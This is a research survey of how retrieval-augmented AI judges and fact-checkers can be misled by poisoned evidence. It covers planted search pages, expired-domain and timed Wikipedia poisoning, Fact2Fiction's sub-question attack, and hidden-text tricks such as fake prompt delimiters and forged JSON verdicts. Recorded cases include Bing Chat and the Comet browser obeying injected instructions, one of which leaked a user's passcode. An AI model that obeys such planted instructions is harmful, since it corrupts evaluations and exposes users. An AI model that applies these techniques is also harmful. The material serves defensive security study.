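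The evidence seems to favor the gap explanation for when such pages surface. Stronger evidence of a successful campaign would be the network's pages appearing often on subjects that reliable outlets cover well. SearchGEO can't settle this because it didn't test whether planted pages could outcompete real ones for a place in the search results. It does show that real coverage doesn't always protect a model once planted pages are there. In its attacks with three planted pages, up to seven real results remained in the list, and Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the attacker's choice in most cases.

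A false page counts as evidence for a judge whoever wrote it, so the writer's motive matters less than the shortage of good pages on the subject. Judges may run into such shortages more often than chatbots do, because they search for single claims, which are narrower than most users' questions, and because the system of Badshah and colleagues searches only when the judge is unsure.

### A cache filled before training

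If the developer collects the evidence before training, the planted page has to be online and ranking well on the day of the crawl. But the cache won't include later corrections. If a website takes down a false article a week after the crawl, the judge can still read the cached copy for every rollout on that prompt.

Tong Chen and colleagues filled the cache for their binary retrieval-augmented reward by searching for the responses recorded in WildChat, so an attacker's page has to match the wording of an old conversation. WildChat is public, and an attacker who guesses that a developer will use it can read the text that will become the query. But the old response may never mention the claim the attacker cares about. If a 2023 conversation about kettles doesn't mention the K2 recall, Google is unlikely to return a page denying it. When a rollout later mentions the recall, the system can only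 choose among the pages already in its cache.

The group requires at least three pages per prompt, which removes some of the most obscure subjects, where a planted page might have been the only evidence. However, the pages do not have to be independent. An attacker with three sites on an obscure subject could in principle meet the minimum, and the training set would then include a prompt whose evidence is entirely false.

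The last filter is BM25, which selects the chunks and will usually pass over one that is mostly about something else. This makes it harder to attack through a stray comment on an unrelated page, and it can also exclude hidden instructions that don't mention the subject. It doesn't filter out a false article that is on topic, because an attacker would naturally use "Ostrell", "K2", "handle" and "recall", the rare words that BM25 weights heavily. The published description sets no limit on how many of the eight chunks may come from one page, so a single relevant article of about 4,100 tokens could fill all of them.

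Retrieving evidence separately for each claim also changes which text a planted page competes with. In the VeriScore baseline that Tong Chen's group trained for comparison, each claim was its own query, and the verifier read the four highest-ranked chunks of 256 tokens. A paragraph about the kettle's recall then competes only with other text about the recall, whereas with the whole rollout as the query it also competes with text about the kettle's price, capacity and colour.

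### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

An attacker may not need a high search ranking if the developer takes evidence from a fixed list of web addresses or a scheduled copy of a website. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on both. Those attacks targeted training data, but an evidence cache would have the same weakness.

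Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the domains expire after the list comes out, and whoever buys them decides what later users download from them. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's compilers and its users see different content. For every dataset they priced, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images. They bought a few expired domains, recorded requests without serving any false content, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

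An attacker can replace a page in an evidence cache by buying its domain if the developer saves only the pages' addresses, or publishes them for others to fetch again. The attacker needs to know which addresses are on the list and buy the domain before the next download. If the developer also saves the text, buying the domain later has no effect.

The Wikipedia attack depends on timing. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia also publishes complete copies of itself, which developers use as data. For English Wikipedia the copying started on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated when the process would reach a given article by adding the time it had taken to reach the article in the previous copy to the start time of the new one:

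t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_i is the time when article i is copied, t_0 is the time when copying starts, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous copy. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore edit an article just before it was copied, and the false text would stay in the published copy even if an editor removed it from the live article an hour later. The group made no edits themselves, but estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% across the other languages they examined. They expected editing limits and IP bans to keep real attackers well below these figures.

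Such an edit could reach a system like FactAlign, which uses a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The attacker would have needed to edit the right article at the right hour, years before anyone trained a model with that copy.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began to include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. The group also added optional hash checking to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets published after the first version of the paper still did not include hashes. Hash checking also excludes files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. For Wikipedia, the group proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added.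 Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability.

### Attacking a judge that asks several questions

In the cases described so far, the attacker has had to predict only one query. Some fact-checking systems split a claim into several questions and search for evidence on each. These systems check public claims rather than another model's answers, but they are similar enough to judges that search to be worth studying in detail.

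An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, writes false passages about a claim and puts the claim at the front of each one so that the retriever finds the passage. This works less well if the system never searches for the whole claim. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rumour that the actor Sean Connery had refused in a letter to appear in an Apple commercial. PoisonedRAG produced passages in which friends of Connery confirm the letter. A fact-checker that asks who first published the letter would look elsewhere and discover that it came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple.

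Fact2Fiction imitates the splitting. It assumes that the attacker can submit the claim to the fact-checker beforehand and read the verdict and its justification, but knows nothing about the system's models or design. The attacker can also add a fixed number of passages, m, to the evidence store for that claim. Two language-model agents, a Planner and an Executor, divide the work.

The Planner breaks the claim into up to ten sub-questions and decides on a false answer to each. It uses the justification to aim these answers at the reasons the fact-checker gave. In one example, a system rejected the claim that a food bill in New Zealand banned gardening, on the grounds that the bill did not restrict personal gardening. Fact2Fiction's planned answer invents registration rules that would restrict personal gardening in practice. The Planner then gives each sub-question k a weight w_k for its importance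 in the justification, and divides the passages in proportion:

m_k = m · w_k / Σ w_s

Here m_k is the number of passages for that sub-question, rounded to a whole number, and the sum is over all sub-questions. The Planner then guesses up to five search queries for each sub-question. The Executor writes the passages, each at most 30 words long, and puts one of the guessed queries at the front of each to help the retriever find it.

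He and colleagues tested the attack on three systems, Simple, InFact and DEFAME. Simple searches for the whole claim and decides from the five closest passages. InFact writes sub-questions, answers each with its own searches, and combines the answers. DEFAME plans new searches as evidence comes in, without a fixed list of questions. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers have annotated, with evidence from Google searches. The group tested each system only on claims it had judged correctly before the attack, which left 265 for Simple, 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact.

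The poisoning rate is the number of planted passages as a percentage of the clean ones. Each claim had 823 clean passages on average, so a 1% rate means about 8 planted passages and an 8% rate means about 66. The attack success rate is the share of claims whose verdict flipped from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

| System | Attack | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 49.4% | 54.7% | 57.4% |
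| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 53.2% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 40.9% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 52.0% | 58.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 43.1% | 42.3% | 45.3% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.6% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim weakens PoisonedRAG, whose success at the 8% rate falls from 57.4% on Simple to 42.4% on DEFAME. Fact2Fiction recovers most of the difference because a few well-aimed passages can make up a large share of what the system retrieves. At the 1% rate on DEFAME, Fact2Fiction's planted passages made up 64.8% of those retrieved. PoisonedRAG's share was slightly higher, at 65.6%, but it flipped fewer verdicts, so the content of the passages mattered as well as their number.

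Removing the guessed queries lowered the attack's success on DEFAME at the 8% rate from 63.6% to 49.4%. Removing the weights lowered its success on InFact at the 1% rate from 46.0% to 33.6%, slightly below PoisonedRAG's. The weights come from the justification, so publishing explanations helps an attacker who can plant only a few passages.

None of the three defences tested stopped the attack. Rewording the claim before checking it lowered success on DEFAME at the 1% rate from 42.4% to 39.4%. Filtering out passages that cluster together lowered it to 26.0%, compared with 10.0% for PoisonedRAG, probably because Fact2Fiction's passages are more varied. A filter for unnatural phrasing would do little, because the planted passages scored much like the clean ones.

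Two assumptions make it hard to apply these rates to a judge used in training. He and colleagues put passages straight into the evidence store, while a real attacker would have to get Google to return them. Their attacker also sees the judge's justification for the exact claim, whereas developers rarely show outsiders the explanations their judges write. An attacker with only general knowledge of the judge would probably do worse, particularly with few pages.

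Splitting may not protect every judge either. SAFE's searches for a fact are all about that fact, and it doesn't check the fact against the others in the answer. The fact-checkers examine one claim from several sides, so a false passage about one side may conflict with a true passage about another. SAGE is closer to the fact-checkers because it searches in successive rounds.

### Links in the answer being scored

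Some judges open the pages that an answer cites, or read the documents that a search agent retrieved before it wrote the answer. To reach these judges, the attacker has to get the page into the answer's sources, and the judge's own queries don't matter. Usually the answering model has to find the page by searching, so the SafeSearch and SearchGEO results apply to this step. A model could also write an address from memory, and if the domain has expired, anyone can buy it and put a page there.

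The page has to be online when the answering model searches. If the judge works from a stored copy of what the model read, later changes to the page don't affect the judgment. If the judge opens the link again, the page must still be online, and its owner can change it between the two visits, as in split-view poisoning. The model might then read a balanced review and the judge something quite different, or the reverse.

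An attacker can also make the search snippet differ from the page behind it, so a judge that reads only snippets sees different content from one that opens the page. SearchGEO tested a version of this on search agents, with a false claim in the snippet and neutral text on the page. The attack succeeded in only 1.2% of cases on average, far less often than attacks using consistently false pages.

Even without such tricks, a judge that relies on the answer's own sources loses much of its value as a check, because its evidence includes the page that misled the answering model. If the judge is the same model, it may find the answer convincing for the same reasons. Yimeng Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of answers on consumer technology from 0 to 1. When an attack had succeeded, the model that wrote the answer rated it 0.609 on average, while an outside model rated it 0.297.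 When the attack had failed, the ratings were close, 0.796 and 0.747. In SafeSearch, an AI evaluator gave agents that chose their own searches a helpfulness score of 92.2 out of 100 with the fake site present and 91.4 without it. Neither study's evaluators searched the web, so these results show what a judge can miss when it looks only at the answer.

### Documents supplied for a grounding check

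To mislead a grounding check, an attacker has to write or alter a document before a user uploads it or a developer collects it. They don't have to rank high in search results or predict a query. Guessing which document someone will choose is difficult, though, unless it comes from a source many people use, such as Wikipedia or a manufacturer's manual. A false document also affects only answers about that document.

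Where a planted page can reach the judge, the attack can be nearly certain to work. Suppose someone edits a buyer's guide to include the false claim that Ostrell has never recalled a kettle, and a model repeats the claim in its summary. A judge that works perfectly will mark the claim as grounded because the guide supports it. That label misleads only a developer who takes it to mean the claim is true.

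The person who selects the document may catch an obvious falsehood, but the judge may read text that person never saw, because web pages can contain text that browsers hide and text-extraction programs pick up. SearchGEO compared two kinds of hidden text in otherwise identical pages. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice in 2.3% of cases when the hidden text contained instructions and in 18.2% when it contained false factual claims. Most of the other models resisted both, averaging 0.3% for instructions and 2.4% for false claims.

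## Instructions hidden in retrieved pages

An instruction on a planted page affects a verdict only if the software that turns web pages into prompt text keeps it and the verifier then follows it. Instructions get through this software fairly easily because it keeps much of the text that page owners hide from human readers. Whether the verifier follows an instruction depends on the model and the action requested.

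### From web page to prompt

Suppose the attacker's kettle-review page includes an instruction for AI systems to mark claims about an Ostrell recall as incorrect. The instruction is in white text on a white background, so shoppers don't see it.

The judge's software downloads the page's HTML, the code that browsers use to draw the page. A text extractor removes the code and keeps the words, which the software cuts into chunks. The retriever picks the chunks that best match the query, and the software pastes them into the verifier's prompt alongside the scoring instructions. None of these steps draws the page, so the colour of the letters makes no difference, and the attacker's line looks like the sentences around it.

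Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested a system of AI agents that he runs at home by publishing a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI readers. The tool that extracted the page's text dropped two of them, one in an HTML comment and one in an image's text description. The other four reached the agents as ordinary text. On the page, they were in white text on a white background, a block styled not to display, a one-pixel element and a visible note. In all three runs the agents answered his question correctly, listed the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. This was one person's test of one system, but it shows separately what extraction removed and what the models ignored.

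*PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a detector for hidden prompts, notes that text can also be hidden by placing an image over it. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes fonts altered so that the letters on the screen differ from the letters that software extracts, which matters for grounding judges that read uploaded documents. Some systems load the page in a browser and keep only the text a visitor would see, as *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) did for one version of its test pages. That should remove the block that browsers don't display, but perhaps not the white letters, which browsers do draw.

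Website owners already do this. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two internet-scanning services, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% were in places that browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and HTTP headers (technical details that a server sends with a page). Most of these would not reach a judge that reads extracted text. The other 4,608 were in ordinary page elements, which an extractor keeps. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the instructions were hidden, 236 were visible, and most of the rest had been removed or were no longer there.

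To test whether models obey such instructions, the researchers gave 13 models 100 of the pages to summarise, each in four forms, and checked all 5,200 replies by hand. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of cases when the page was plain text, 1.1% when it was HTML or a structured outline of the rendered page, and 0.2% when it was the server's raw response. Khodayari and colleagues attribute the difference to clues in the code, such as a comment marker or a styling rule, which suggest that the text was not meant for readers. Plain text, the form most judges use, has none of these clues. Some of the sampled instructions were presumably in headers or comments that the plain-text version leaves out, so the rate among models that actually read the instruction could be higher than 3.9%. The test covered only summarising, and none of the models was acting as a judge.

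### No reliable marker between evidence and orders

Khodayari and colleagues trace the weakness to applications that put the developer's instructions and outside data into a single natural-language context, with nothing reliable to separate them. Database software can receive commands and data through separate channels, which prevents it from running a customer's name as a command. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens and has to infer from wording and position which parts to follow.

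The verifier prompt that Tong Chen and colleagues published for their binary reward is a typical example. It begins with the verifier's role, a list of what counts as an error, the scoring rules and the required output format. The retrieved chunks follow, between plain-text lines that mark the start and end of the search results. The user's question and the answer being evaluated come next, with similar markers, and a final line repeats the output format.

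Anyone can type those markers, so an attacker who has read the prompt could put a copy of the closing line in a page, followed by text that seems to come from the operator. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes this attack on language models that judge whether a web page is a phishing attempt. The page contains text that imitates a closing tag or the end of a document, and the model may treat whatever follows as new, higher-priority instructions. The same text doesn't affect a browser, which follows strict rules about where a document ends.

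Operators' rules are also easy to imitate because they are ordinary sentences. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of the encyclopedic knowledge stored in language models, includes a verification prompt that allows three verdicts and puts the evidence below the rules. One rule, partly in capitals, forbids the verifier to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. An attacker could add another emphatic sentence to the evidence about when to count a claim as refuted, and only its position would distinguish it from the real rule.

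Models often recognise injected text, as Saxton's agents did, but he doesn't rely on this because the next page will be worded differently. A model can also point out a malicious instruction and still follow it, as happened in six of the runs by Khodayari and colleagues.

### Verdict, search and output format

The most direct instruction tells the verifier which verdict to return, and an attacker who has seen a published prompt can use its exact vocabulary. Under the binary rule, the whole answer loses its reward if the verifier obeys a single instruction to report a contradiction. If a judge checks claims separately, the page can affect only the claims whose searches returned it.

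Some of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found would suit this purpose, although most were written for search assistants. On one site, 540 pages carried text that called the page the authoritative source on its subject and told AI systems to trust no other. A verifier that obeyed this instruction on the attacker's kettle page would disregard the regulator's recall notice even if it had retrieved the notice. Another 502 instructions called for only positive reviews, and 48 asked hiring software to favour a job applicant. Those 48 are probably the closest in the collection to attacks on an AI judge, since hiring software also scores what it reads.

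An instruction can also try to influence the judge's later searches. In SAGE, text that claims to settle the question, or that names a particular site to consult, could steer the remaining rounds. A grader that browses, like the copy of o3 that OpenAI used for GPT-5, might open a second page that the attacker also controls. On the live web, Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 instructions on a single site that told AI systems to send their users to a different address and stop there. A judge that stops early may never find the regulator's notice, and its verdict of "not enough evidence" would look legitimate. The verifier for the binary reward makes no searches, so these instructions can't affect it.

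The judge's output format is the third target. Tong Chen and colleagues require a reply in JSON, a structured data format, with one field for a brief explanation and another for the score. If an injected instruction makes the verifier reply in another format, the software can't read a score, but the training or evaluation run still needs one. The developer may have set a default score. If the default is 0, the attacker can lower the score of any answer that brings up the page, true or false, without persuading the verifier of anything. If the default is 1, every such answer passes. If the software discards the case, the subject disappears from the data, and a retry will usually send the same chunks.

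AI judges can return malformed replies without any attack. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) asked models to grade answers as 1 or 0. Llama-3.1 8B sometimes returned a null value, and the researchers counted these replies as incorrect. The web already contains many instructions that could cause the same problem. More than half of those that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 8,469, ask for corrupted output such as random numbers or endless repetition. The people who wrote these instructions seem to be targeting programs that copy websites, but a judge that retrieves such a page reads the same text.

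### Snippets, chunks and summaries

How a judge shortens web pages determines how much of an instruction it sees.

Judges that read only search results, such as SAFE, leave an attacker little space. An instruction has to fit in a sentence or two, and the search engine selects the words, so a line hidden at the bottom of a page is unlikely to appear. But BAFE and SAGE also read page titles, which the site's owner writes, and search engines sometimes take a snippet from the description in a page's metadata. A snippet can therefore include text that a full-page reader would miss if its extractor kept only body text. Khodayari and colleagues found 213 instructions in metadata tags and 8 in titles, so few people have tried these places so far.

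Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *SearchInject* that a hidden instruction has no effect if the judge selects chunks of text and leaves out the one containing it. Earlier tests often skipped this selection step by putting the hostile text straight into the prompt. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested every step from an ordinary query to the model's response, and reports that malicious text could reliably rank as the most relevant even among many harmless documents.

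For a judge that uses 512-token chunks, the attacker's simplest method is to put the instruction inside a good paragraph about the kettle. The retriever scores the chunk as a whole, so it retrieves the instruction along with the paragraph. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested something similar by adding one unrelated sentence to the end of a highly relevant passage. All five retrievers they tested still ranked the altered passage in the top five for more than half of the queries. These retrievers compare meanings, but an added sentence should do little harm to a BM25 score either, because it removes no keywords. The fixed chunk size also protects the judge from very long pages. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models full HTML, 20.3% of runs failed with an error, mainly because pages were too long for some models. With plain text, 0.7% failed.

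A separate summarising step, like the one in SAGE, puts another model call between the page and the verdict. An instruction about how to score claims may make little sense to a model that is only summarising, and its paraphrase may leave the instruction out. The 3.9% rate for plain text is the best available estimate of how often summarisers obey instructions that people really publish. The rate was 8.0% for small models, which matters if a developer uses one for this step to save money.

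If the summariser follows the hidden instructions, the summary step makes things worse, because the final call reads a sentence written by the judge's own system, without the odd phrasing or position that might have revealed the attack. Even a summariser that recognises the instructions as suspicious can pass them on. Saxton's agents repeated the suspicious instructions to warn him about them, and in a judge the next model call would read that warning, including the instructions.

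### Tests on models that judge retrieved passages

The closest experiments use relevance judges, which are language models that score how well a passage answers a query. Search researchers use them in place of human assessors, and a factuality judge could use one to filter evidence. Like factuality judges, relevance judges read retrieved text, but they also score that text.

Tamber and Lin tested five retrievers, four rerankers (models that reorder the first results of a search) and two relevance judges. They used queries from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, a standard test of search systems. The judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B, scored passages from 0 to 3. OpenAI and Meta have since released newer models. In one attack, the researchers repeated the query inside a randomly chosen passage. In another, they inserted a random, unrelated sentence into a highly relevant passage. The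 inserted text contained no instructions to the model.

| Systems | Success means | Query three times at the start of a random passage | One unrelated sentence at the start of a relevant passage | One unrelated sentence at the end of a relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | Passage in the top five | 34–47% | 33–66% | 54–84% |
| Rerankers | Passage in the top five | 43–61% | 42–74% | 88–97% |
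| GPT-4o | Score of 3 | 0.0% | 53.2% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Score of 3 | 0.2% | 22.6% | 17.6% |

Repeating the query fooled the retrievers and rerankers fairly often but almost never the judges. The unrelated sentence fooled all three. With that sentence at the start of the passage, GPT-4o gave a score of at least 2 in 97.9% of cases and a 3 in 53.2%. The 3s are better evidence that the judge was misled. Its instructions define a 2 as a passage with some answer to the query, possibly hidden among extraneous information, which describes the altered passage quite well, but a 3 is for a passage dedicated to the query.

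Both figures show that a good passage usually keeps its place even when it contains a sentence that doesn't belong, so a relevance judge is a poor filter against injected instructions. Neither figure shows that a judge obeys such instructions.

Tamber and Lin also ran a test closer to fact-checking, using SciFact and CLIMATE-FEVER, whose queries are claims to verify, while most TREC queries are questions or keywords. They put the claim at the start of a random passage and asked Llama-3.1 8B to score it. The model gave a 2 or a 3 in 25.3% of SciFact cases and 15.9% of CLIMATE-FEVER cases, compared with 0.5% for the 2019 TREC queries. A weak judge may therefore treat a passage that merely repeats a claim as evidence. PoisonedRAG puts the target query at the front of its planted passages to help the retriever find them, and when that query is a claim, this might help mislead the judge too.

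Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) did test instructions in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*. They added either phrases from the query or an instruction to passages from the 2022 TREC collection, in eight languages, and compared the judges' scores with those of human assessors. The false-positive rate is the share of passages that the judge overrated. Tong Chen and colleagues used one of the same judges, Qwen3-32B, as their verifier.

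| Judge | No injection | Query phrase in English | Instruction in English | Instruction in seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 69% | 18–38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 54% | 31–62% |

English instructions tripled the false-positive rate of GPT-OSS-20B and doubled that of Qwen3-32B. A Russian instruction worked better on Qwen3-32B than an English one, at 62%, so an English-only filter would miss some of the most effective text. Instructions in Irish, Swahili or Thai hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. The paper is short and preliminary, and its baselines differ slightly between the text (19% and 23%) and the table. Vo and colleagues worry more about the query phrases than the instructions, because a filter they tried caught most of the instructions. Stronger open models have appeared since, but developers can keep running old ones.

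The gap between 3.9% and these figures probably comes more from the instructions than the models. Khodayari and colleagues used text that site owners had written for unknown AI systems, and much of it asked for things unrelated to the task. Vo and colleagues used instructions written for the judge's task and placed inside the passages it had to score. An attacker targeting factuality judges would write the second kind. Still, a verifier told to ignore a recall notice differs from a relevance judge told to rate a passage highly, because the verifier has other passages that may contradict the instruction. None of these experiments put instructions into the evidence a judge used to score another model's answer.

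Most research on the security of AI judges places the hostile text in the answer being judged. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 such attacks, and many succeeded. Liu and colleagues also attacked through the answer. In early trials they found modern models fairly resistant to direct injection, and they switched to a subtler attack. They used OpenAI models including GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the disagreement with Vo and colleagues may reflect stronger judges. Studies cited in *CrackedPDFs* found that hidden text in academic papers could change the scores that language models gave those papers in reviews.

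These results apply to retrieved evidence only by analogy. A judge is asked to assess the answer, so it has a reason to discount any self-praise there, but its prompt usually presents the search results as the standard for that assessment. Li and colleagues also found that robustness varied widely with the wording of the judge's prompt, even among clear and well-structured prompts, so a judge that resists injected instructions under one template may not resist them under another.

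## Recorded attacks on browsing assistants and what carries over to judges

Most recorded prompt injection attacks involve browsing assistants, which read web pages for a user and then answer a question or carry out a task. Some records are demonstrations, in which researchers write a hostile page and show how an assistant responds to it. Others are hostile pages that security companies found on the live web. Demonstrations show only that an attack can work, while pages found on the live web show that somebody tried one, usually without evidence that any assistant followed the page's instructions.

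### Demonstrations by researchers

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant. Bing Chat could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser, where it read whatever page the user was viewing. The researchers used the sidebar on HTML files stored on their own computers, with instructions inside comments that the browser didn't display. (The extraction tool in Saxton's test dropped a comment, but the sidebar evidently passed comments on.) Because the researchers put nothing on the public web, no other user could run into the instructions, but they also skipped the step of getting a page into search results.

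Several of these attacks would be useful against a judge. In one, an injected instruction made Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. The model had almost certainly learned in training that he won one, so a judge's own knowledge of a subject may not protect it.

Another instruction told Bing Chat to give no answers from The New York Times. When the researchers asked for US headlines, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When they asked about the newspaper itself, Bing Chat replied that it was known for spreading misinformation and had lost its credibility. It also searched for support, and in one session it cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's verification tick, although the removal has no bearing on the newspaper's reliability. If a page told a judge that searches in rounds, as SAGE does, to distrust the regulator that announced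 the kettle recall, the judge might similarly search for support and cite real articles for a wrong conclusion.

The researchers also corrupted Bing Chat's searches. It displayed its search terms, so they had it replace each letter with a lookalike character. The terms looked normal on screen, but the search returned useless results, and the model sometimes made up an answer and cited an unrelated page. If this worked on a judge that writes its own queries, the judge would find no evidence about the recall, and a developer who checked the log would see a sensible query.

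Other demonstrations are less relevant to judges because they depend on deceiving a person or misusing a tool. Bing Chat got a user to reveal his name and offered him a link that would pass it to the attacker. An email assistant that the researchers built as a test forwarded a hostile message to the user's contacts.

Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates. They reported that their instructions often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required. Their work is good evidence of what an attacker could make one 2023 product do, but not of how often the attacks would work on a newer one.

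The Guardian found the same problem in the search tool that OpenAI was offering to paying ChatGPT customers (Evershed, 2024, *ChatGPT search tool vulnerable to manipulation and deception, tests show*). When the newspaper asked ChatGPT to summarise web pages that contained hidden content, hidden instructions could change the answers. ChatGPT could also return malicious code from a site it had searched.

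An advisory from the security company Tenable (2025) described how a site can hide such a page from ordinary visitors. Its researchers' test site checked each visitor's request headers and served the injected page only if they matched those of the AI search bot. Everyone else received a harmless page, which Bing could index as usual. A developer who audits a judge by opening its sources in an ordinary browser would therefore see the harmless page, and would need a stored copy of the text the judge received to detect the difference.

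In 2025 the demonstrations moved on to AI browsers, which can click, type and use a person's logged-in accounts. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, reported a flaw in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. According to a passage quoted in Willison's (2025) blog entry of the same title, when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's request. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes the demonstration, in which a Reddit comment led Comet to fetch a one-time passcode from the user's Gmail and reveal it to the attacker in the comment box. The attacker only needed to be able to comment on someone else's website.

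Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity put in an incomplete fix two days later. On August 13, testing appeared to confirm a patch, but Brave later found that it hadn't fully solved the problem, according to a timeline by the software site ToolsLib.

In October 2025, Brave disclosed a second flaw in Comet and one in another AI browser, Fellou, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. Comet let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. An attacker could write instructions in nearly invisible text, which the software apparently recovered by character recognition and then treated as commands, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*. Faint text can also reach a judge that loads a page in a browser and keeps only what a visitor would see, because the text is technically visible even though hardly anyone would notice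 it.

Brave makes a competing browser and is developing an assistant that acts for users, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. But Perplexity's attempted fix suggests that the first flaw was real. Kaul Sahib also writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

### A page written for an AI advertisement reviewer

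The live attack that comes closest to targeting a judge appears in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount, invented customer comments and a "Buy Now" button that sent visitors to a shop on a different domain.

The attacker had hidden instructions in the page's code, aimed at an AI system that checks advertisements. The attacker presented them as new system instructions, falsely stated that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement, and repeated the approving verdict several times. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported case of a malicious injection designed to get past an AI-based advertisement review. Unit 42 doesn't name a particular reviewer or platform as the target.

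Much like a verifier, an advertisement reviewer reads untrusted text and returns a decision from a short list. Unlike the judges in the earlier sections, it assesses an advertisement rather than another model's answer. It also assesses the hostile page itself, whereas a retrieval-augmented judge reads a planted page as evidence about something else.

The page contained 24 separate injection attempts, and the attacker had labelled the methods in the code by layer, which suggests they were working through a list of known tricks. Unit 42 says the attacker made repeated attempts to maximise the chance of success, because a security tool may catch most of them and still miss one. Repetition could also work against a judge that reads pages in chunks, because spreading copies through a page makes the retriever more likely to select a chunk that contains one.

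Many of the 24 attempts would probably never reach a judge that reads extracted text. Unit 42 did not test this, so the right-hand column below is inferred from how text extractors usually work.

| How the attacker hid the instruction | Would a judge that reads extracted text receive it? |
|---|---|
| Text of zero size, fully transparent, off-screen or in the background's colour | Probably, unless the extractor checks the styling |
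| A block that browsers don't display | Often, as in Saxton's test |
| The value of an HTML attribute | Usually not |
| A data section inside an image file written as code | Depends on the extractor |
| Text that JavaScript decodes and inserts after the page loads | Only if the judge's software runs the page in a browser |
| Words that JavaScript draws as a picture | Only if the judge reads images of pages |

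The attacker also disguised the wording. Some attempts put invisible characters between letters, substituted lookalike letters from other alphabets, reversed the text, or encoded it in several layers, all of which can defeat a filter that searches for particular phrases. Others repeated the command in languages including French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. One used JSON punctuation to try to close the data structure holding the page's text and add a field recording that the advertisement had passed validation. The verifier for the binary reward also returns its score in a JSON field, so a similar trick might produce a forged verdict in the correct format, which would be harder to spot than a reply the software can't read.

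Unit 42 observed the page and its hidden text but did not show that the evasion worked. It calls the case a bypass in its heading, but states in the report that it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed advertisement checker. The scam page being online doesn't show whether the evasion worked, because people could have reached the page without any AI system approving it.

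The case is still useful evidence about motive, because someone running a scam expected an AI system to review the page and thought it worth trying to influence the verdict. The scammer also had an advantage that someone attacking a factuality judge would rarely have, since advertisers usually find out whether an advertisement ran and can submit a changed version if it didn't.

### Measurements of the live web

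Unit 42 describes twelve other cases. Most would do little to a judge that can only return text, because the attackers wanted an AI agent to delete a database, buy running shoes, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. But some of the pages were written to get a favourable opinion. A spa in Costa Rica hid a request for positive reviews, a job seeker's site included an instruction for AI systems to rate the candidate as extremely qualified, and a site imitating a betting platform had a footer describing it as the only trusted source. These pages could mislead a judge that retrieved them, even though they were written for other AI systems.

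The most common aim in Unit 42's telemetry was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Khodayari and colleagues also found that requests for corrupted output were the most common type. Unit 42 gives no totals and doesn't say whether it counted pages or individual instructions. If it counted instructions, the advertisement page with its 24 attempts could account for much of the 9.5%.

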